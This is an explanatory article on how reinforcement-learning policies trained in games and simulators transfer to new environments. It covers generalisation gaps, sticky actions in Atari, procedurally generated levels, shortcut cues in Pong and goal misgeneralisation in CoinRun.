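# How strategies learned in games and simulators transfer to the real world

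## What it means for a learned strategy to transfer

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Its policy, or strategy, is the rule it has learned for choosing an action from what it observes, and its environment is everything it interacts with. Learning this way takes a great many trials, so agents usually learn in games or in simulators, which are computer models of physical systems such as robot arms or roads. A policy transfers when it still works in an environment that differs from the one where the agent learned it.

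*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning has equalled or exceeded human performance in backgammon, Go, chess, poker, video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, and a few tasks nearer to engineering, such as cooling a data centre. It adds that these agents did not make the step from simulation, where problems are closed and have one precisely defined reward, to reality, where problems are open-ended and have many rewards that seem ill defined. This is fair for general-purpose agents but too strong for single tasks, because some policies trained in simulators do run on physical robots. Explaining why some policies transfer and others fail requires a little formalism.

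### Learning one maze

One example is a maze on a five-by-five grid, where the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and the exit is in the top-right. The state is the square the agent is in. The actions are moving up, down, left and right. The transition function gives the next state, which is the neighbouring square, or the same square if a wall blocks the way. The reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other move. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each move $a$ in each square $s$.

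At first the agent wanders until it happens to reach the exit. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the moves that led there, and over many attempts, or episodes, the agent learns a route. To make short routes worth more than long ones, designers usually multiply a reward that arrives after $t$ earlier moves by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that exits on its eighth move receives $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, and one that exits on its twelfth receives about 0.31. The sum of discounted rewards over an episode is the return, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

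This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Often the agent sees less than the full state. A robot in the maze might sense only the walls beside it, so two different junctions look alike. A policy that takes in its whole history of observations and actions can tell them apart, and can also use that history to adjust to an unfamiliar maze while moving through it.

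In this maze, an agent that can find its way through mazes in general and an agent that has learned a list of eight moves both earn 0.48. Their scores differ only when someone moves the walls, and for a long time researchers seldom made such changes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in much work on popular benchmarks, including Atari video games and simulated walking robots, researchers tested each policy in exactly the environment where it had trained. That would count as a basic error in most other machine learning, where programs are usually tested on data they have never seen. When researchers did change the environment slightly, or merely changed the random seed (the number from which a program derives its random choices), the policies often failed.

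### A family of levels

To describe that failure one needs a way to talk about many mazes at once. Call each concrete instance of an environment a level: one layout of walls, say, or one setting of friction and lighting. A contextual Markov decision process is a whole family of levels together with an index, the context, which picks out one of them. The context can be a random seed from which a program builds the maze, or a list of physical quantities. Kirk and colleagues write the family as

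$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c)).$$

Here $C$ is the set of contexts, and $p(c)$ is the distribution over them. $S'$ contains the ordinary states, such as squares in the maze, and $p(s'|c)$ is the distribution of starting states in context $c$. $A$ is the set of actions, $O$ is the set of possible observations, and $\phi$ is the function that turns a state and a context into what the agent sees. $R$ and $T$ are still the reward and transition functions, but both may now depend on $c$. The context can change only between episodes.

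Almost anything can therefore differ from level to level. In the survey's example of a self-driving car, the weather and time of day change what the cameras show, the road surface changes how the car responds to its controls, and the destination changes what counts as success. In medicine, the patient is the context, since patients differ in their measurements and in how they react to treatment. A simulator and the physical system it imitates can also be treated as two groups of contexts in one family. Of the 55 research environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state or layout and 29 vary appearance, but only 19 vary the dynamics, meaning the effects of actions, because rearranging or repainting objects is less work than building a physics engine with adjustable physics. The most common tests therefore provide the least evidence about how a strategy handles different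 physics, which matters a good deal for robots.

An agent trains on levels drawn from one distribution, $p_{\text{train}}$, and is tested on levels drawn from another, $p_{\text{test}}$. Let $J(\pi, p)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ on levels drawn from $p$. The problem is to find a policy with a high $J(\pi, p_{\text{test}})$ by training only on levels from $p_{\text{train}}$. This is called zero-shot transfer because the agent gets no further training in the new environment. The policy may use its memory to adapt within a single episode, but it may not practise on a test level and then try again.

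The restriction seems strict, and Kirk and colleagues expect that engineers will often be able to relax it. They defend it for two reasons. First, deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, often needs too many trials and makes too many dangerous mistakes to learn from scratch after deployment. Second, when the stakes are high, people will want to audit a policy before they use it, and they will probably have to repeat the audit each time the policy changes.

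### Three kinds of test, and the gap between scores

The survey distinguishes three relations between the training levels and the test levels.

- **The same environment.** The agent trains and is then scored in one maze. A high score is compatible with pure memorisation.
- **New levels from the same distribution.** One program generates all the mazes; the agent practises on some of them and the test uses the rest. In Procgen, a set of video games built for this purpose, the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. Memorised routes no longer suffice, but a habit that happens to work across everything the generator produces still does.
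- **Levels from a different distribution.** The test mazes come from another source, or the agent leaves the simulator for a physical building. The name for such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use is distribution shift.

Distribution shifts vary in severity. Suppose the training mazes were 5 to 15 squares wide, with floors ranging from dry to damp. A maze 25 squares wide is outside the training range in one respect, and a maze that wide with an icy floor is outside it in two. A subtler shift occurs when familiar features appear in a new combination, such as a maze 15 squares wide with a damp floor when every maze that wide in training had a dry one.

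The usual measure of how much a policy loses on unfamiliar levels is the generalisation gap, its average score in training minus its average score on the test levels:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi, p_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, p_{\text{test}}).$$

A policy that averages 95 in training and 60 on new levels has a gap of 35, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. A bad policy that averages 10 on both has a gap of 0, and an agent that presses buttons at random would also have a gap close to 0. If the training average fell from 95 to 70 and the average on new levels stayed at 60, the gap would shrink from 35 to 10 without any improvement on new levels. The gap can also vanish or turn negative because the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels. When training and testing take place in the same environment, the gap is 0 by definition, so the older benchmarks could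 not have revealed a problem.

For these reasons, Kirk and colleagues recommend the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. The gap is most useful when a policy will be used in conditions unlike any available test. Suppose one training method yields scores of 95 in training and 65 on test levels, and another yields 70 and 62. The first method scores higher on both, but someone who plans to use a policy in new conditions might still prefer the second, because its training score has so far been a better predictor of performance outside training.

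### What games provide and reality often does not

Chess suits trial and error in several ways. Its rules never change and define every legal move. Each game soon ends in a clear win, loss or draw, and losing uses up nothing but computing time. The main benefit of such easy repetition is the amount of experience a program can generate. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs, which mathematicians had written over many years, and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

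Easy restarts are usually the first feature of games to be lost in the real world. A walking robot that falls may break, and somebody has to set it upright. The laws of physics stay fixed, but the robot's transition function changes as its joints wear and its floors get wet. Scores are slow to arrive and open to argument. In Silver and Sutton's example, a health assistant might have to combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels into one reward. The possible actions are also harder to specify, since a person told to tidy a kitchen can do things that no designer listed in advance. The contextual Markov decision process does not capture this last difference because it lets everything except the set of actions vary between levels.

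These are matters of degree. Formal mathematics is a real subject, but it has nearly every convenience of a game. A data centre's electricity meter gives a clear score, but the data centre can't be returned to an earlier state to try again.

Silver and Sutton propose to avoid the difficulty by letting agents learn from the real world over months or years, with rewards based on measurable consequences. Four years earlier, Kirk and colleagues had judged deep reinforcement learning too inefficient and unsafe to learn that way from the start. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because even an agent that keeps learning after deployment has to perform tolerably well on its first day, as Kirk and colleagues' survey points out. Its performance on that day depends on zero-shot transfer.

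### Two meanings of "chaotic"

People often explain the difference between games and life by calling life chaotic. The word has two meanings, and they lead to different remedies.

In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting conditions grow very fast. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is chaotic when it swings widely. If two copies start a distance $\delta_0$ apart, the distance after time $t$ is roughly $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ for some positive $\lambda$, until it is about as large as the system allows. If the distance doubles every second, one millimetre becomes about a metre in ten seconds. Even a simulator with perfect rules will therefore give wrong long-range forecasts, because nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly. A policy may still work if it observes the system many times a second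 and corrects as it goes, because it then only has to be right about the next moment.

In ordinary speech, "chaotic" means disorderly. A kitchen with three children in it is chaotic because many unplanned things happen, some of which a simulator's designer did not think to include. Frequent correction helps here too, but only if the policy can respond appropriately to what it observes. The difficulty is distribution shift, and the natural remedy is to train under a wider range of conditions.

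Disorder and sensitive dependence can each occur without the other. Pinball has fixed rules, but small differences grow quickly in it, while an untidy warehouse where everything moves slowly may have no significant sensitive dependence. Most people who say that reality is too chaotic for a game-trained agent mean that it is too disorderly.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a more useful distinction, between kind and wicked learning environments, while studying when people should trust their intuition. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) defines a kind environment as one where people get accurate and timely feedback. In a wicked one, the feedback is missing or misleading, and people can grow confident in judgements that are quite wrong. His standard example is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for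 spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues and carried the disease from one to the next on his hands, so his predictions kept coming true and he grew more confident in his method.

By this definition almost every game is kind. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later changed the definition in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They compare the setting where someone learns with the target setting where the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match closely and wicked if they do not. Their running example is a manager who has seen how well a recruitment test predicted performance and now uses it on new candidates. They wrote about human judgement; the right-hand column below extends their cases to trained policies.

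| Learning setting and target setting | The manager | A trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Match exactly (kind) | The test predicts performance perfectly | The same maze again |
| Match apart from random error (kind) | The test predicts performance imperfectly | New mazes from the same generator |
| Learning covers only part of the target (wicked) | Low scorers never got jobs, so nobody saw their work | A car trained in dry weather and used in all weathers |
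| Target covers only part of what was learned (wicked) | Strong candidates have stopped applying, unknown to the manager | Training on easy and hard mazes, use on hard ones only |
| Partial overlap, for systematic reasons (wicked) | Those hired had good mentors, which raised their performance | A simulator with correct walls and wrong friction |
| Nothing in common (wicked) | The manager judges by looks | A policy that follows wall colours unrelated to the exit |

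Under the later definition, whether a setting is kind or wicked depends on both where something is learned and where it is used. The five-by-five maze is a kind place to learn about that same maze, but it may be a wicked place to learn about a building. Calling games kind and the world wicked is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify where the learning will be used.

Hogarth and colleagues also distinguish random mismatch from systematic mismatch. Heavy noise can make predictions less accurate than a mild systematic error does, so predictions can be poor even in a kind environment. More experience averages out noise but may not reduce a systematic error. If a simulator has the wrong friction, training for another billion episodes will fit the policy more closely to that friction. Hogarth and colleagues consider a changing environment wicked at first sight, but kind if the learner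 can pick up the pattern of change from experience, as people do with the seasons. This is a reason to vary conditions when training an agent.

### Why assumptions are unavoidable

Kirk and colleagues argue that there is probably no training method that makes policies generalise better in every new situation. They draw an analogy with David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem of 1997, which concerns algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem. Averaged over all possible problems, every such algorithm does equally well, so one that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

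Training can likewise fail to help a policy in a new situation. Suppose an agent reaches a fork unlike any in its training, with a blue door and a red door. The exit is behind the blue door in one possible world and behind the red door in another. A policy that chooses blue with probability $q$ succeeds with probability $q$ in the first world and $1-q$ in the second, so its average over the two worlds is one half for every value of $q$. Training on other forks doesn't change this unless something links those forks to this one and makes one of the two worlds more likely.

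Kirk and colleagues offer this as an analogy, not a theorem about policies. They note that anyone can construct a family of levels in which the training levels carry no information about the test levels, and they think it is almost certainly impossible to derive guarantees from the definition of a contextual Markov decision process alone. Real families of levels have more structure, which a method can exploit if it assumes the right kind. The most common assumption is that training and test levels come from the same distribution. Another is that a few underlying facts determine everything that matters, however many pixels the camera image has, so a policy can safely ignore the rest. A third is that the environment consists of parts that mostly don't affect each other, so what an agent learns about one part still holds when another changes.

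Whether a policy can safely ignore a change depends on where it is used. A policy that has learned to ignore colour will cope with a repainted maze, but it will do badly in a factory where yellow paint on the floor marks the area within reach of a moving machine. Anyone who claims that a method improves generalisation therefore needs to specify which changes it is supposed to withstand.

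## Memorised levels, accidental cues and wrong goals

A policy can solve the five-by-five maze by relying on incidental features of that maze. It may have memorised eight moves, it may follow a line of paint that happens to lead to the exit, or it may head for the top-right corner, where the exit has always been. Each of these policies gets the best possible score in training. The memorised moves fail if the walls shift, and following the line stops working if the floor is repainted. A policy that heads for the corner may survive both changes, but if the exit moves, it will still navigate skilfully to the corner instead of the exit. Researchers have found all of these failures in video games, usually by changing one feature of a game and keeping the rest the same.

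### Memorised moves in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, long the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning, lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. The console had no source of randomness, so a game always began in the same state and the same sequence of joystick movements always led to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score without using any information from the screen, by repeating a sequence that had once scored well. Engineers call this open-loop control, whereas a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what it observes.

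In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used a program called the Brute, which does nothing but exploit the problem, to demonstrate it. The Brute stores every history of actions and screens it has met as a branch of a tree. Because the game is deterministic, it needs to try an action only once after a given history to learn the exact result. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best sequence so far, plays that sequence, and occasionally inserts a random action in search of a better one. In an earlier test, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

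The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is called sticky actions. At each step there is a probability $\varsigma$ that the game ignores the agent's choice and repeats the action it carried out before:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma, \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent has just chosen, $a_{t-1}$ is the action the game last carried out, and $A_t$ is the action it carries out now. The usual setting is $\varsigma = 0.25$. If a stored sequence changes the joystick's position ten times, the chance that all ten changes happen on time is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. With twenty changes, it is 0.3%. A policy that chooses actions from the current screen is affected much less, because the average delay is only $\varsigma/(1-\varsigma)$, a third of a step, and the policy can correct for it immediately.

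Machado and colleagues had the Brute and a Deep Q-Network (DQN) play five games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. A DQN is a neural network that learns from screen images how much each action is worth. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
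| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN, the network that looked at the screen. With sticky actions, the Brute was hardly better than random play. Random play earns about 219 points in Asterix, 70 in Seaquest and 138 in Space Invaders, according to measurements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). Sticky actions barely changed DQN's scores, so most of what it had learned was not a fixed sequence. In Freeway, the Brute never found a good sequence even without randomness, so memorising does not always work in deterministic games.

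Other researchers had already tried to discourage memorisation by varying the start of each game, either by making the agent wait for a random number of frames or by starting from a position that a human player had reached. Both methods leave the game deterministic from then on, and programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones affects the whole game, but it can ruin a good policy. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong action can send the player over the edge. With sticky actions, an agent that tries to cancel a jump before it lands next to the edge will probably succeed.

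Sticky actions have since become part of the standard protocol. They test whether a policy responds to small disturbances around a familiar route, but the route and the level's layout stay the same.

### CoinRun, Procgen and the number of training levels

To find out whether agents had memorised layouts, researchers used procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random seed. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and another agent on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels.

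With the smaller training sets, agents scored far better on the levels they had practised than on new ones. The gap was substantial below about 4,000 levels and had not quite closed at 16,000. This was surprising at the time, because a person who can finish a hundred levels of a platform game can usually finish the next one. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games a year later. Agents trained on few levels again did much better on those levels than on new ones, and in some of the games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Beyond a certain number of levels, adding more raised the training score too, because memorising had stopped being practical and what the agents learned instead worked better even on levels they had already seen.

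In *Understanding the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Yang and colleagues found that the visual features a network had learned in generated games carried over to new levels, but its use of those features to select actions did not. Such a network may detect a pit in an unfamiliar place and still not jump. Changing only the images, such as by recolouring or cropping them during training, can therefore solve only part of the problem, though they found that simple additional training tasks helped about as much as the best of these image-based methods.

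### Uncertainty about which level it is

Dibya Ghosh and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021). An agent trained on 200 levels can usually recognise each of them and act with certainty. On a new level, it may see the whole screen and still be unable to determine the right action, because many rules fit the training levels equally well but lead to different actions on the new one. In effect, the agent cannot identify which level it is in. Ghosh and colleagues therefore treat the new level as partially observable, like a maze in which a robot senses only the nearest walls, although the agent's uncertainty comes from limited training data rather than a missing sensor.

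In symbols, let $D$ be the set of training levels, and let $p(M \mid D)$ be the probability that the agent is facing environment $M$, given what those levels revealed. A policy meant for new levels should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. This is an average over all the environments that are still possible. Ordinary training maximises the average over $D$ alone, and the best policy for $D$ can do very badly by the other measure.

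Suppose a room has two doors and only one leads out. The agent is 60% sure from the look of the room that it is door A, and door A is the right one in 60% of new levels. The wrong door is locked, and pushing at it uses up one step but does no other harm.

- **Always door A.** This is the most likely door at every step, so a policy that simply picks the likeliest action pushes at it forever. It gets out immediately in 60% of levels and is stuck in the other 40%.
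- **Door A, then door B if A fails.** The agent always gets out, after 1.4 attempts on average. It needs a memory, because the room looks the same after a failed attempt as before it.
- **A random choice at each step.** An agent without a memory can choose door A with probability $q$ each time. It also gets out eventually, after an average of $0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$ attempts. The best value of $q$ is about 0.55, which gives an average of almost exactly two.

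If the reward for leaving is 1 and the discount factor is still 0.9, always choosing door A has an expected return of 0.6. Trying B after A fails has an expected return of $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.96$. The agent had only one attempt at the earlier fork between a blue door and a red one, but here it can use a failed attempt to decide which door to try next.

Ordinary training does not teach this habit. By the end, the agent has memorised which door is right in each of its 200 levels, so trying the second door never earns a reward, and the algorithm gradually removes the randomness that would have helped on new levels. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a game in which an agent sees a picture and keeps guessing what it shows until it is right. On unfamiliar pictures, policies from ordinary training tended to repeat the same wrong guess, even though eliminating wrong guesses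 would have worked.

The two-door example assumes that a wrong attempt is harmless. The Oxford research group OATML studied the opposite case, a grid on which the agent has to reach a green goal and one step into red lava ends the episode. Agents that performed perfectly on a small number of training grids still walked into lava on new ones. The group then trained nine networks separately and averaged their estimates of how good each action was, so that one network's overestimate of a fatal step counted for less. They also trained a second program to predict whether an action would be fatal and to block it if the predicted probability exceeded one half. Both changes reduced deaths without reducing the number of grids solved.

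In CoinRun, averaging over five agents did not significantly reduce deaths. A jump can take about five steps to end in lava, and the player cannot steer in mid-air. OATML suspect that the average switched between different agents' plans from one step to the next, so the player carried out none of them properly. Disagreement among the five agents still helped warn that the player was about to die, so that a person could take over. It helped most when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the danger was one step away, and less after 200 levels or for dangers up to ten steps ahead. Acting well under uncertainty thus requires an agent to estimate what it does not know and to have a safe way to respond, and training only on familiar levels does not reward either ability.

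### The Pong agent that follows the wrong paddle

Training on more levels does not stop an agent from relying on a cue that works in all of them. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right. The clearest example comes from the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth. The computer opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The height of the opponent's paddle therefore predicts the height of the ball well, and agents learn to position their own paddle by it.

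Observers could easily miss this. Researchers often inspect a neural network by mapping the parts of the image that influence its decisions. For Pong agents, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, but they do not show how the network uses each one. The only conclusive test is to break the connection between the ball and the opponent's paddle.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, altered Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play, since the games' source code is not public. In their "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent trained on normal Pong with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, won by an average of 16.0 points in the normal game and lost by 12.6 against the lazy opponent. An agent trained against the lazy opponent from the start won by 18.1. The altered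 game is therefore no harder to learn, but the original agent had never needed to rely on the ball alone.

That comparison is worth making for every altered game, and its result varies. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the enemies from Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, and the falling barrels from Donkey Kong. PPO agents trained on the normal games scored 0 in both altered versions, but so did agents trained on the altered versions. When there is nothing to hit or avoid, agents score only at the end of a long climb, and random exploration rarely gets that far. These versions are much easier for people but probably harder to learn by trial and error, so a score of 0 is weak evidence of a shortcut.

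### How people and agents cope with easier games

Blüml and colleagues used this method to compare agents systematically. Earlier tests had mostly made games harder, and an agent that fails a harder game may lack the skill it requires. They therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier for a person, or at least no harder. They tested six kinds of agent that learn from screen images, and several others, on 32 variations of 17 games. (The paper's text also gives the number as 30, but the appendix lists 32.) The agents had trained only on the normal games, in most cases for 200 million frames and with sticky actions.

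For 15 of the games, they also recruited people online. Each person practised one normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and the analysis covers 128 of them, leaving out those who had technical problems or had plainly stopped playing. The main text gives a figure of 134 without explanation. Either way, there were only eight or nine people per game.

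The study's measure of change subtracts what random play would earn in each version. If $M$ is a player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, the change is

$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{normal}})}{|M_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{normal}}|}.$$

A value of −100% means the player has become no better than random. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that learn from images, lost more than half its score on 10 of the games, and the others did worse. The table shows some of the scores.

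| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: own boxer coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

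In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When every car was stopped, which makes crossing trivial, PPO lost most of its score and DQN scored nothing. In Boxing, a change of colour alone reduced two nearly perfect agents to the level of random play.

People scored lower on the altered versions of two games. In Bank Heist, where the altered version has police cars that constantly chase the player but awards more points for each robbery, the average score fell slightly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score fell by 37% on the study's measure, compared with 87% for IMPALA and 98% for PPO. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired, since many were already doing worse before the maze changed, or that they had learned a safe path that the new maze lacked. If the second explanation is right, people also memorise routes, though less rigidly than the agents do.

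The design favours people in several ways. Blüml and colleagues chose 15 altered games that most agents failed and that they expected people to cope with, so "10 of 15" is not an estimate of how often agents fail when a game becomes easier. In other variations the agents' scores did not fall. PPO, for example, scored 391 in the original Breakout and 413 after all the blocks had turned red. People always played the altered version last, after more practice. They were also beginners, so their scores had little room to fall. In Pong, people went from losing by 15 points to losing by 12, which counts as a 55% improvement, while IMPALA, still much the better player, went from winning by 9 to winning by 6, which counts as a 10% loss.

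None of this explains why an agent that excels at Boxing should fail when its boxer changes colour. The study is good evidence that shortcuts are common among agents trained on fixed games, but weaker evidence for the general contrast with human intelligence in its title. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that Atari games are visually simple and may not represent more realistic settings, that their variations have no common scale of difficulty, and that developers may eventually fit agents to the variations themselves.

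They also tested giving agents a list or a map of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. This helps when only appearance changes. In the Boxing test, the score of an agent that received only the objects, without the background, fell from 94 to 80, while PPO's fell from 99 to −1. The most robust of these agents, SCoBots, uses decision trees to choose its actions and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses. An agent that receives the exact positions of both paddles and the ball can still steer by the wrong paddle.

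IMPALA's relative robustness has no clear explanation. Blüml and colleagues think its way of collecting experience and its smoother updates may be responsible. But they also describe its neural network as more complex than the other agents' networks, and they did not test these differences separately.

### The coin at the end of the level

In Pong, the agent could no longer play without the cue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure in which the agent can still play. The researchers trained agents on many generated levels of CoinRun, where the player starts at the left and the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place that the player could reach.

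The agents jumped over the obstacles, avoided the enemies, generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which worked as well as going to the coin during training and seems to have been easier to learn. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skill in a new environment but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.

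The score alone can conceal a wrong goal, because an agent that runs through a level will sometimes collide with the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that calculation predicted, so the coin had some influence on them. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment after training on 100,000 levels. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper plausibly attributes the difference to better avoidance of monsters, lava and dead ends. Training on 100,000 levels gives ample protection against memorisation, but it did not protect against learning the wrong goal, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

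Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games.

- **Cheese in a corner.** A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner.
- **Colour or shape.** An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether colour or shape was what mattered.
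- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were precious. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen to show how many the player has.

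Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such substitute goals because they involve simpler features, as "right" is simpler than "coin", or because they provide more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does when every reward requires a key.

### Lost skill and misdirected skill

An agent that stumbles about in a new maze and one that walks briskly to the wrong corner may both score 0. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. One is that the policy is directed at some goal $R$, and the other is that it is an arbitrary device $d$, a table of moves with no particular destination. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the possible goals or devices with prior weights $\eta$:

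$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A policy counts as a case of goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and its paths are on average more probable under the goal explanation ($p_{\text{agt}}$) than under the device explanation ($p_{\text{dev}}$). In a small grid where both probabilities could be calculated, paths that led reliably to the exit's old position were about eight million times more probable under the goal explanation. Another policy had memorised one route and moved at random once off it. Its paths fitted the device explanation better, and the method gave only a 7% probability that they came from a goal-directed agent.

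Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation becomes impossible in large environments and that it is hard to choose sensible prior weights for the possible goals. The definition also describes behaviour, so it does not imply that the network internally represents a goal or plans how to reach it.

The Pong agent is hard to classify. Delfosse and colleagues count it as a case of goal misgeneralisation because they take its goal to be following the opponent's paddle, but one can also say that it has the right goal and a poor method of finding the ball. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) separates shortcut policies from shortcut reward functions. Pong fits better as a shortcut policy, since the agent no longer does anything that would count as playing well. The distinction matters mainly because the two kinds of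 failure have different consequences. Langosco and colleagues regard misdirected skill as more dangerous than incompetence, which causes accidents, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach states that an incompetent one never would.

An agent's goal can be hard to identify even when its behaviour is clearly goal-directed. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level and not simply to the right. Its training algorithm used two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions were highest beside the end wall, and over 950 images they showed no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the player reached the wall, the actor kept going right, through it and away from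 the place the critic rated highest. The agent was rewarded for coins, but the critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall and the actor had learned to go right, so an engineer who examined only the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

### How much variety corrects a wrong goal

A correct reward function did not prevent any of these failures, but in CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training helped. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and higher percentages helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

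In the maze with the cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse did better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. A little variety was not enough in this game, so no fixed percentage of unusual levels can be relied on in every game.

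Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain why. In their setting, returns lie between 0 and 1, and a level is distinguishing if an agent that pursues the substitute goal there can lose more than $C$ in true return. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average in training. Real training always stops somewhat short of the best possible policy, say within $\varepsilon$ of its return. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training can therefore end with a policy that has the wrong goal. When that policy is used where a fraction $\beta$ of levels are distinguishing, it may fall short by more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy that loses at most 0.02 in training can lose more than 0.45 in use.

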